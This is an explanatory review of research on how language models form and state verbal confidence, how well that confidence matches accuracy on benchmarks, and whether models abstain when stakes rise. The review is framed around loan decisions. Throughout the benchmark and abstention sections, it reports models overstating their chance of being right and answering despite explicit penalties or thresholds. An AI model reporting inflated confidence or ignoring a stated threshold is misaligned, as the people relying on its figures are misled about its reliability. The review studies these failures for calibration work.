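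In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated when a model forms the confidence it states. Most of their experiments used Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, and then a request for a confidence rating. A model reads from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't reflect the later request. If the model worked out its confidence only when asked, changing those activations should have little effect on the rating.

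The researchers calculated the difference between the model's activations on high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Adding this difference at the line break raised the confidence rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. Making the same change one token later had no effect. The researchers also replaced the line-break activations from a high-confidence answer with those from a low-confidence answer to another question. The rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.

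Another experiment traced how this information reaches the output. The model writes its rating immediately after a final colon in the prompt. Using a short version of the prompt, the researchers blocked the model's attention from that colon to the line break, which changed the rating in about 21% of cases. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than a control did. The model therefore appears to assess the answer as it processes it, store the result just after the answer, and retrieve it when the prompt asks for a rating. Tests on Qwen 2.5 7B and on Magistral Small, which reasons before answering, also suggested that the result is stored at the line break. In Magistral, the reasoning text carried confidence information too, so disrupting the line break alone had little effect.

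The stored information included more than how probable the answer's words had been. Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Stated confidence was still a worse guide to correctness than the answer's average token probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

Models may represent how likely they are to be right differently from how confident they will say they are. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted two linear formulas to the activations of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One predicted how often the model answered a question correctly over 50 attempts, and the other predicted its stated confidence. Both worked on new questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first explained 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the second explained 85%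 of the variation in stated confidence.

But the two formulas relied on almost unrelated patterns of activation. Miao and Ungar compared the patterns by cosine similarity, which is 1 for patterns that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, since the researchers fitted one formula on prompts that asked only for an answer and the other on prompts that asked only for confidence.

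They also compared the average difference in the model's internal patterns between high- and low-confidence cases with the average difference between high- and low-accuracy cases. In a version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training, the similarity between these two differences rose to 0.26 when the model rated its chance of answering correctly without giving an answer. It fell as low as −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response. The negative figure doesn't mean that the model was most confident when it was wrong, because it compares internal patterns. Still, these results are a reason to doubt that asking for a decision and a confidence number in the same record is the best way to obtain the number.

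Other components may push the number up directly. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for such components in two 3-billion-parameter models. They took factual questions that each model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with the correct one. In some cases, the model's confidence dropped sharply even though the new answer was correct. The researchers used those cases to look for the components that had inflated its confidence in the wrong answer. They traced most of the effect to a small group of components, largely in the middle and later layers. Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections between components eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' internal preference for high numbers over low ones.

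Adjusting the ten highest-ranked components lowered Qwen2.5-3B's ECE from 0.49 to 0.11 on one set of questions, and its Brier score from 0.43 to 0.13. For Llama-3.2-3B, a strong adjustment lowered ECE from 0.57 to 0.02 but gave a slightly worse Brier score (0.16) than a gentler adjustment (0.15), which left ECE at 0.06. The stronger adjustment may have lowered ECE simply by moving every confidence number towards the model's average accuracy.

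Miao and Ungar also built a correction that estimates the model's accuracy from its activations, then adjusts the activations so that the stated confidence matches that estimate. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Both corrections require access to the activations, so a lender using a commercial model over the internet can't apply them and has to rely on the prompt.

### Prompts meant to improve the number

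Telling a model to be well calibrated doesn't seem to help much. Dai and Wang gave GPT-5.2 the role of a calibrated forecaster and found almost no change in sensitivity on MMLU. Zhang and colleagues instructed models to make their stated confidence reflect the probabilities in their final layer, but this didn't significantly strengthen the relationship between the two. Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest a possible reason. If a model assesses its answer while processing it, an instruction can change how the model turns that assessment into a number without making the assessment more accurate.

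Example scores have more influence, but often an unhelpful one. Zhang and colleagues gave two worked examples, each with an answer and a confidence score, to models without instruction training. When both examples had the same score, the models tended to repeat a narrow set of values, which weakened the link between stated confidence and token probability. Very high example scores raised the models' own scores. Examples with different but adjacent scores, such as 5 and 6, worked better. If a lender's prompt includes a sample record with a confidence of 0.95, the model could report 0.95 more often.

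Before requesting a decision, the lender can ask in a separate call how likely the model is to decide a file correctly. This resembles the condition in which Miao and Ungar found the internal signals for confidence and accuracy weakly aligned. The resulting number describes how hard the file is for the model and can't reflect an error the model makes later when it decides.

The lender could instead keep a single record and move the confidence field ahead of the decision. Kumaran and colleagues' experiments suggest that this would be a mistake for a model that doesn't reason first. Changing the activations just before the answer had no effect on confidence, and the useful information appeared only once the model had processed the answer. A model that reasons before it writes the record may already have settled on a decision, so the order could matter less. Neither study compared the accuracy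 of stated confidence under different field orders, so a lender would have to test this itself.

Another approach makes the model consider plausible alternatives. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models give high confidence to several incompatible answers when they judge each one separately, and this approach addresses that fault. Miao and Ungar credit Tian and colleagues with a prompt that asks for several candidate answers, and describe the resulting scores as better calibrated. Cacioli cites a more recent method by Wang and Stengel-Eskin in which the model generates its own plausible wrong answers.

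A loan decision has two options, and a lender can ask the model about each in a separate call. Suppose the model gives a 0.90 probability that approval is correct and a 0.60 probability that denial is correct. These add up to 1.50, so at least one is too high. Dividing each by the total gives 0.60 and 0.40, which are consistent with each other but not necessarily calibrated. The size of the excess may also be useful, because a file for which the model gives both decisions a high probability is a good candidate for human review. If the model gives both probabilities in a single call, it can easily make them add up to one, for example by writing 0.95 and 0.05, which hides the inconsistency.

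A lender can also vary the prompt and combine the results. SteerConf, a 2025 method, asks for confidence under prompts that range from cautious to confident, then aggregates the scores. This makes the result less dependent on any one wording, but each extra prompt adds to the cost. Miao and Ungar's correction had substantially lower calibration error than SteerConf in every model they tested, which suggests that varying the prompt leaves much of the models' internal information unused.

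## How closely stated confidence matches accuracy

Language models tend to overstate their chance of being right on hard questions and understate it on easy ones. Most of the evidence comes from questions with known answers, such as exam questions. A few tests use outcomes that nobody could predict with certainty, which makes them closer to high-stakes decisions such as whether to approve a loan.

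### Hard and easy questions

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They preregistered the study, committing to an analysis plan in advance. The models answered in JSON and stated either the probability that their answer was right or a probability for each option. The models' confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy averaged 79%.

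That nine-point gap hides errors in both directions. The figures below are averages across the 11 models for five of the six question sets.

| Question set | Confidence | Accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| Checking supplied answers, about half of them wrong | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| True-or-false general knowledge | 92% | 82% | +10 |
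| Science trivia | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| Reading comprehension from a college entrance exam | 82% | 94% | −12 |

The models' confidence varied much less than their accuracy. On the logic puzzles, four models got about 96% right with an average confidence of 94%. The other seven got 37% right but averaged 78% confidence. A lender that saw only the confidence numbers would have had little warning that the second group was usually wrong.

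Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s. If confidence is a noisy signal that responds only partly to difficulty, it will be too high when accuracy falls and too low when accuracy rises, even without any wish to impress.

### LifeEval: a test with known odds

The question sets in the table differ in more than difficulty, so comparing them can't show that difficulty causes the effect. Michael and colleagues built the sixth set, LifeEval, which varies only difficulty. Each question gives an American's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

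US government life tables supply the right probability. Let $q_i$ be the chance that someone of that sex who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. For a person who has reached age $a$, a guess of $k$ falls within $r$ years with probability

$$P = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} q_i \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j), \qquad \text{counting only ages } i \ge a.$$

The product is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$. Multiplying it by $q_i$ gives the chance of dying at age $i$. The researchers compared the model's confidence with $P$, so chance variation in individual deaths didn't affect the result. Even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on average.

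When the guess had to be within one year, the models were overconfident, with an average confidence of 34.2% when the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%. Between the two conditions, the true probability rose by 82 percentage points, but stated confidence rose by only 46.

Models marketed as reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six chat models, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 compared with 0.150. The two groups guessed ages about equally well (54.2% and 52.8%), so the difference lay almost entirely in how well they judged their own guesses. Michael and colleagues also measured how steeply overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the best achievable accuracy, and a slope of 1 means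 that it doesn't fall at all. DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.05, while Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 1.00, so it was about as confident of guessing within one year as within 20.

Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables, which are public. A language model judge found strong evidence of specific table values in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it found such evidence in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 responses, and that model's expected calibration error (ECE) was still only 0.040. Memorization therefore can't explain all of the good calibration.

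### Comparison with a simple guess

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 somewhat newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 200 questions with four options each and kept them private, so the models couldn't have seen them in training. A quarter of the questions tested spatial reasoning, a quarter exact arithmetic, and a quarter the recall of a particular word from a well-known book. The rest were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models returned a JSON record with an answer and a probability, and each model answered every question three times.

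The researchers compared the models with someone who picks an option at random and always states 25%. The expected Brier score of that strategy is

$$0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875.$$

Five of the 15 models scored worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367.

A perfectly calibrated model can have a Brier score worse than 0.1875. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% scores $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. This can't explain Flash-Lite's score, because a model that always states its overall accuracy can't score worse than 0.25. Flash-Lite stated either about 25% or at least 80% in nearly all its answers, and it was severely overconfident on the spatial and word-recall questions.

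The study's one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, had almost the same Brier score as Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.105) but lower accuracy (70.5% against 82.7%). Had each stated their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. The volunteer's confidence numbers therefore improved the score by about 0.10 and Gemini's by about 0.04. The volunteer was better at telling which answers were doubtful, and Gemini matched the volunteer's Brier score because it answered more questions correctly, though one person is a tiny sample.

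GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at the low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one, but was slightly worse, at 0.121, at the high one. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models were underconfident. They usually stated about 25% confidence but were right more often than that, perhaps because some options were easier to rule out than the authors intended.

### Results from strict JSON records

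The closest match to a lender's structured record is JEVal, a benchmark that Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, assembled from 36 existing datasets. They used 10,938 multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions to measure accuracy and calibration. Each language model had to answer in JSON that followed a strict schema, giving the chosen option, a confidence number and a probability for every option on multiple-choice questions, and only the probability of yes on yes-or-no questions.

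The paper doesn't specify whether the ECE for multiple-choice questions uses the confidence field or the probability listed for the chosen option, and the schema allowed the two to differ. The results therefore describe the probabilities that models write in JSON records, but not the confidence field specifically.

Each cell below gives accuracy and then expected calibration error (ECE). GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, which OpenAI released in September 2026, ran without reasoning, and GLM-5.3-Flash ran with reasoning. Jev is a decision model, so it computes its probabilities instead of writing them as text.

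| Model | All questions | Medicine (800) | Law (1,800) | Finance (59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 79.9%, 0.131 | 92.6%, 0.050 | 76.6%, 0.172 | 83.1%, 0.146 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 80.9%, 0.116 | 93.0%, 0.048 | 78.2%, 0.157 | 94.9%, 0.038 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 80.4%, 0.078 | 94.3%, 0.021 | 74.4%, 0.150 | 93.2%, 0.051 |
| Jev | 78.4%, 0.053 | 87.9%, 0.018 | 71.3%, 0.049 | 89.8%, 0.085 |

The ECE of 0.02 to 0.05 on the medical questions is small enough for many uses, and all three language models answered more than 92% of them correctly. But these are exam questions, which describe textbook patients and have one agreed answer.

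The finance results are weak evidence about lending decisions. All 59 finance questions are yes-or-no questions about company reports, and none is about whether a borrower will default. With so few questions, a 95% interval for GPT-6-Sol's accuracy runs from about 72% to 91%, and the ECE figures are at least as uncertain.

Several of the legal datasets use real court decisions, and GPT-6-Luna's calibration differed widely between two of them. On a set of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, it was right 92.0% of the time, with an ECE of 0.025. On US Supreme Court opinions, it was right 56.5% of the time, with an ECE of 0.285. A law firm that relied on the overall ECE of 0.157 would be too suspicious of the model's answers on the European cases and far too trusting of its answers on the Supreme Court opinions.

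The number of options also matters. Duan and colleagues used two sets of Chinese legal exam questions from the same source, one allowing a single answer and the other allowing several. For the second set, they made every possible combination of answers a separate option. GPT-6-Sol's accuracy was 90.5% on the first set and 70.0% on the second, and its ECE rose from 0.073 to 0.266. The multiple-answer questions are also harder in other ways, so the extra options may account for only part of the change. Approve-or-deny decisions avoid this problem, but it may arise when a lender asks a model to choose one of 15 combinations of loan size and interest rate.

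Long lists of options also led to probabilities that made no sense. Duan and colleagues calculated a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for all the options. This score can't exceed 2 if the probabilities sum to one. On the multiple-answer legal questions, six of the nine language-model configurations, including GLM-5.3-Flash but neither of the two GPT-6 models, averaged more than 2, so many of their lists must have summed to far more than one. All of those records had passed validation because the schema checked only that each number was between 0 and 1. A lender's separate code for checking that fields agree should therefore also check the sum of the probabilities.

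Leaving failed responses out of a calibration measure can make a system look more reliable than it is. JEVal counts a missing or invalid response as a wrong answer when measuring accuracy but excludes it from the expected calibration error (ECE). On one test of finding entries in long texts, GPT-6-Sol had an accuracy of 73% and an ECE of zero. Its valid answers were essentially all correct and given with near-total confidence, but the other 27% of requests produced no valid response. A lender should therefore report the failure rate alongside any calibration figure.

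### Why a more accurate model can stay overconfident

Average overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, so it shrinks only if accuracy rises faster than confidence. On Michael and colleagues' true-or-false questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than Claude Haiku 3 (85% against 78%), but the gap in their average confidence was larger (99% against 90%), so Gemini was more overconfident. GPT-o3 was about as accurate as Gemini, at 86%, but its average confidence was 83%, so models of similar ability can evidently report very different levels of confidence.

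JEVal's language models show the same separation between accuracy and calibration. GPT-6-Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash differ by half a point in accuracy, but GPT-6-Sol's ECE is two-thirds higher. Reasoning may explain part of this. Duan and colleagues ran three models both with and without it:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.4%, 0.253 | 70.7%, 0.172 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.8%, 0.170 | 79.5%, 0.101 |
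| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8%, 0.192 | 79.7%, 0.145 |

Reasoning improved both measures in every model, so the GPT-6 results may understate what those models can do with it. But it didn't eliminate miscalibration. With reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained seven points of accuracy but still had a higher ECE than GPT-6-Sol had without it.

The ranking also depends on the metric. GPT-6-Luna's ECE was more than twice Jev's (0.116 against 0.053), but its Brier score across all the options was nearly the same (0.297 against 0.287) because its higher accuracy made up for most of its poorer calibration. A lender that intends to act on a confidence cut-off would need to correct Jev's stated confidence less than Luna's. If the lender plans to recalibrate anyway, Luna's higher accuracy might matter more.

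### From exam questions to loans

Good calibration on exams may not carry over to uncertain outcomes, because exam questions have one right answer, while even a perfect forecaster can't be sure that a particular borrower will repay. Duan and colleagues found that it didn't carry over in a separate test with known odds.

Researchers described a bag of tickets with four labels, gave the number of each, and asked for the probability that a hidden ticket carried each label. The most likely label had a true probability of 36% on average, but Jev gave it 89%. Three language models with reasoning had an average error of 0.1 percentage points or less for the most likely label, and a fourth was off by 0.4. Without reasoning, the errors ranged from 3 to 19 points. Despite its error on the tickets, Jev had a lower overall expected calibration error (ECE) on JEVal than GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash.

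The comparison is somewhat unfair to Jev, because only the language models' prompt explained that the number should not be "the probability that k is the most likely label". Jev may have reported that probability, which could reasonably be high. A lender could encounter the same confusion between a probable outcome and a defensible decision. The language models' results are still encouraging, because they show that a reasoning model can work out and report a moderate probability when the prompt contains the facts it needs.

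However, a loan file doesn't state the odds, and neither does one of JEVal's own tasks, which asks which chatbot response a particular person preferred, given some information about that person. People's preferences are hard to predict, and GPT-6-Sol was right only 52% of the time, with an ECE of 0.30. That error must be largely overconfidence, because underconfidence of that size would put its average confidence near 22%. GLM-5.3-Flash was right 50% of the time but had an ECE of only 0.13.

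LifeEval lies between these two tasks. The model has to estimate the odds of an uncertain outcome itself, but it needs only two facts about the person, and the relevant statistics are public. A lender's applicants differ in many more ways, and no public table gives their default rates under that lender's terms. An ECE of 0.04 on LifeEval is therefore closer to a best case for lending than to a forecast.

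The direction of the errors might carry over better than their size. Suppose a model's confidence also responded too weakly to risk in lending. A borrower with a 98% chance of repaying might get a stated 92%, and one with a 60% chance might get 75%. A lender that approved automatically above 97.5% would send the safe borrower to review unnecessarily. A lender that based interest rates on the same numbers would overcharge the first borrower and undercharge the second. But in Ren and colleagues' tests on real datasets, described earlier, probabilities were often too high or too low across almost the whole range, which would require a different correction.

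## Whether models act on the confidence they state

A model can approve a loan while reporting only 55% confidence that approval is right. If it can only approve or decline, and both kinds of error cost the same, it should approve, because approval is still more likely to be right. But if the lender lets the model refer doubtful files to a person and tells it that wrong approvals are expensive, it should refer the file. A lender that leaves this choice to the model needs it to estimate its confidence accurately and to act on it, and a model could do one without the other. Researchers have tested whether models act on their confidence in factual questions and coding tasks, but not in loan decisions.

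### The threshold as a scoring rule

Experiments usually express the stakes in points. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $c$ points, and abstaining earns nothing. If an answer is right with probability $p$, giving it earns $p-(1-p)c$ on average, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

The threshold is 50% when $c=1$, 90% when $c=9$ and 99% when $c=99$. This rule is the same as the earlier cost-based rule, but in different units. In the example with a £2,000 error and a £200 review, a correct automated decision saves £200 compared with a review and a wrong one loses £1,800, so $c=1{,}800/200=9$.

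Other scoring rules make the threshold $t$ explicit:

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstaining | Answer if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $-c$ | 0 | $c/(1+c)$ |
| $1-t$ | $-t$ | 0 | $t$ |
| 1 | 0 | $t$ | $t$ |

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the second rule and cautions that the rule gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

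### How models respond to higher stakes

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the first rule with penalties from 0.1 to 100, so the threshold ranged from 9% to 99%. The study tested ten models from 2025, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, on school-level maths problems, graduate-level science questions and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The prompt stated the points for each outcome, asked for an answer with a confidence number, and allowed the model to abstain.

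The models answered almost every question, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was highest. They should have declined to answer more often as the penalty rose. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty, which was correct because a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right.

The table gives results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. A decision follows the rule if the model answers when its stated confidence is above the threshold and abstains when it is below. The researchers divided the points by $1+c$, so scores run from about −1 to 0.09, and abstaining every time scores zero.

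| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that follow the rule | Score from the model's own decisions | Score if software applies the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next with reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

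The mismatch was larger on the science questions. At the same penalties, which imply thresholds of at least 91%, GPT-5 nano stated 68% confidence on average, and only 0.5% of its decisions followed the rule.

When software applied the rule to the models' stated confidence, every score in the table improved, but none rose above zero, so always abstaining would have done better. The improvement shows that abstaining more often helps when a model gets most questions wrong, but not that stated confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. On the easy maths problems, GPT-5 nano's stated confidence was lower than its accuracy, so the software rule discarded correct answers and slightly lowered its score.

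Wang and colleagues also told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain, which made almost no difference. But in the same prompt they asked for the model's "best answer" and left the model to work out the confidence threshold from the penalty, which may have discouraged abstention.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried rewarding abstention. In the prompt, they stated the payoffs, asked for a confidence number and added principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. If a right answer earns $a$, a wrong one loses $c$ and abstaining earns $g$, answering is worthwhile when the probability of being right, $p$, is greater than $(c+g)/(a+c)$. With payoffs of +1, −1 and +0.4, the threshold is 70%.

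The researchers varied these payoffs for GPT-5 mini on questions, many of them about obscure facts. Whenever the model abstained, they asked for its best guess to see whether the withheld answer was right.

| Payoffs (right, wrong, abstain) | Implied threshold | Share of right answers given | Share of wrong answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +0.4 | 70% | 90% | 52% |
| +1, −100, +0.4 | 99% | 91% | 53% |
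| +100, −1, +0.4 | 1% | 94% | 60% |
| +1, −1, +40 | Never answer | 68% | 22% |

Making the penalty a hundred times larger had almost no effect, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' results. Making the reward for abstaining a hundred times larger had a big effect, but the model still answered too often. It gave 68% of its right answers even though abstaining earned 40 times as much as a right answer.

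Removing the confidence request from the full prompt also cut the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered from 56% to 25% and made it worse at telling which answers to withhold. In Chatterjee's crossword experiment, confidence fields almost never changed the answer, but here the request changed whether the model answered at all. A lender that adds a confidence field to a record with a referral option should check whether the number of referrals changes.

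The wording of the option to abstain can affect how often models abstain more than the stakes do. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models, with the confidence threshold for answering stated as a percentage. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that instruction and by 5.5 points without it.

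Without the added line, some models also declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average and on 40% for one model. A model that compared a fixed confidence with the threshold would never do this, although random variation or a change in the model's confidence could explain some of these cases.

Poor confidence estimates can't fully explain these failures. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct, stated the threshold and asked them whether to give it. On a scale where following the rule scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the 12 models averaged 0.04. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46, but its abstention rate on ordinary questions rose by only 3.4 points when the threshold went from 50% to 90%.

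### Whether decisions follow confidence

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) kept the stakes fixed and tested whether models' decisions agreed with their own estimates. The researchers offered each model a series of nine contracts to write Python code. A contract paid one dollar if the code worked and cost one dollar if it failed, so a model would maximise its expected profit by accepting only when its chance of success was above 50%. For each contract, the model stated its likelihood of success and then accepted or declined. It also saw the results of the contracts it had accepted. The researchers mixed tasks that the models could and couldn't do in equal numbers, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

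For every model, nearly all decisions to accept or decline a contract could be predicted by whether its stated likelihood of success was above a cut-off. The models were also somewhat risk-averse, requiring more than a 50% likelihood before they accepted. But their estimates were too high, even after repeated failures. If a model states 80% for tasks that it completes half the time, accepting them is reasonable given its estimate but earns nothing on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and made almost no profit.

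Barkan and colleagues call the decisions approximately rational given the models' estimates. The test was fairly lenient, because the researchers fitted the cut-offs to the decisions afterwards. Each model also wrote its likelihood estimate just before its decision, which made it easy to keep the two consistent. And because the stakes never changed, the experiment can't show whether a model would raise its cut-off if errors had worse consequences.

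In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked four models 1,000 four-choice factual questions, measured confidence by the token probabilities of the answers, then repeated the questions with abstention allowed. The models were more likely to abstain on questions where their first answer had a lower token probability.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers shifted Gemma 3 27B's activations towards high or low confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under strong shifts towards low confidence, compared with 7.0% under strong shifts towards high confidence.

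They also told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below $T\%$, with $T$ ranging from 0 to 100. Abstention rose with $T$, but GPT-4o applied the instruction loosely. If $C$ is its confidence in percent, calculated from token probabilities, it abstained half the time when the threshold was roughly

$$T_{50} \approx 1.8\,C - 98.$$

A model told to abstain when its confidence $C$ is below a threshold $T$ should switch between answering and abstaining at $T=C$. GPT-4o abstained too often. At 80% confidence, it already abstained half the time when the threshold was 46%. With the same prompt, Gemma seldom abstained, even at high thresholds. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%, so Gemma's results show what it can do with a favourable prompt.

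### Confidence as readiness to commit

A confidence rating that predicts a model's decisions may still be a poor guide to whether its answers are right. In a later study, Kumaran compared how well confidence predicted decisions and correctness. In the first phase, a model answered a question and then, in a separate call, rated its confidence with one of ten labels or a number from 0 to 100. Neither prompt mentioned abstention. In the second phase, the model saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain.

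Kumaran calculated two AUROCs for each confidence signal. One measured how well the signal separated right answers from wrong ones, and the other measured how well it separated commitments from abstentions. The table covers four models that answered without reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, on two sets of questions. A positive difference means the signal predicted the model's later choice to commit or abstain better than it predicted correctness.

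| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Median difference (choice minus correctness) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated token probability | 0.62–0.80 | +0.02 |
| Stated confidence, ten labels | 0.53–0.65 | +0.13 |
| Stated confidence, 0–100 | 0.51–0.68 | +0.20 |

The last median excludes Gemma 4's results on one set of questions, where it reported a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time. The models did abstain more often on wrong answers than on right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points, so their choices were somewhat related to correctness.

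Two accounts could explain the differences for stated confidence. Let $S$ be the stated confidence, $E$ the model's evidence that its answer is right, $D$ a separate readiness to commit that is unrelated to correctness, and $\varepsilon$ noise:

$$\text{Account 1: } S = E + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{Account 2: } S = E + D + \varepsilon.$$

In both accounts, the model abstains when $S$ falls below a cut-off. Even under Account 1, $S$ would predict the choice better than it predicts correctness, because the choice depends directly on $S$. The differences in the table therefore can't show which account is right.

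To separate the accounts, Kumaran used token probability as a stand-in for $E$ and removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. For the ten-label ratings, the remainder still predicted the later choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median AUROC 0.49, no better than chance). Kumaran takes this as support for Account 2.

The test is less decisive than it looks, because even under Account 1, the noise in a model's stated confidence will help predict abstention if the model abstains based on that number. The practical result is much the same, because part of the stated confidence predicts what the model will do but not whether it is right.

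Models' internal activations suggest that they have a separate readiness to commit to an answer. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on Gemma 4's activations from just after it answered, before it saw the prompt about abstaining. One predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94, and the other predicted whether its answer was correct, with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two classifiers relied on almost unrelated patterns of activation (cosine similarity −0.01). Before the model answered, the AUROCs were only 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the later choice appeared once the model had an answer.

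Kumaran also changed Gemma 4's activations along the part of the stated-confidence pattern that didn't overlap with the token-probability pattern. Shifting them towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, while shifting them towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model seldom abstained anyway. This suggests that the confidence number and the later choice depend on a shared internal state, but it doesn't show that writing the number causes the choice.

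In four reasoning models, stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median difference of 0.16. But token probability no longer had a clear advantage over stated confidence in predicting correctness. Stated confidence did better in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare the two, probably because a reasoning model has largely settled on its answer before it writes the final token.

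If a model's high stated confidence and its automatic approval of a loan both come partly from the same readiness to commit, their agreement is not an independent check on the decision. A lender who sees both in a record might be more reassured than it should be.

### How far the findings conflict

Many of these results are compatible because the studies measured different things. A model could answer whenever its stated confidence is above 50%, regardless of the penalty for wrong answers. Its decisions would perfectly follow the order of its confidence, which is what Barkan and colleagues looked for. But with a penalty of 9, it would answer every question on which its confidence is between 50% and 90% when it should abstain, which is the failure Wang and colleagues measured. If its confidence were also only loosely related to correctness, as Kumaran found, many of the decisions consistent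 with its confidence would be wrong.

The studies disagree about whether models respond to an explicit threshold. The models in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment did, and Moon reports that four frontier models in an earlier study did too. The models Moon tested hardly responded. They were mostly much smaller and answered without multiple-choice options. Kumaran and colleagues also told their models to estimate a probability first, and presented abstention as asking a better-informed model for help. No study varied these features one at a time, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

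A lender can test its own model by sending it the same past files with different stated costs of error, such as 1, 9 and 99 times the gain from a right decision. The model should refer more files to a person as the cost rises, and it should rarely decide a file itself after referring the same file at a lower cost. Sending some identical requests twice would show how many of these reversals are random. If the number of referrals barely changes, the lender shouldn't rely on the model to decide which files a person needs to review.

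## Recalibrating stated confidence with labelled cases

If a model barely responds to the cost of errors when it chooses which files to refer, software can make that choice instead by comparing the model's stated confidence with a threshold, though the lender usually has to recalibrate that confidence first. In the invented batch of 100 decisions, the software would treat a stated 0.95 as 0.85, the share of those decisions that were right. Recalibration needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works with commercial models.

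### Collecting, fitting, testing and monitoring

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect past applications for which the lender knows the right decision, and run the current model on them with the current prompt and schema.
2. Use some of these cases to fit a mapping from stated confidence to observed accuracy.
3. Test the mapping on the remaining cases.
4. Apply the mapping to new applications and keep checking it against their outcomes.

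Running the current model on old files saves time. A lender that used new decisions would have to wait a year to observe one-year defaults, and it might have replaced the model by then. The old files should contain only what the lender knew when the customer applied, since a later note about missed payments would reveal the outcome. Declined applicants have no repayment record, so the model's answers about them must be checked against something else, such as an experienced underwriter's decision.

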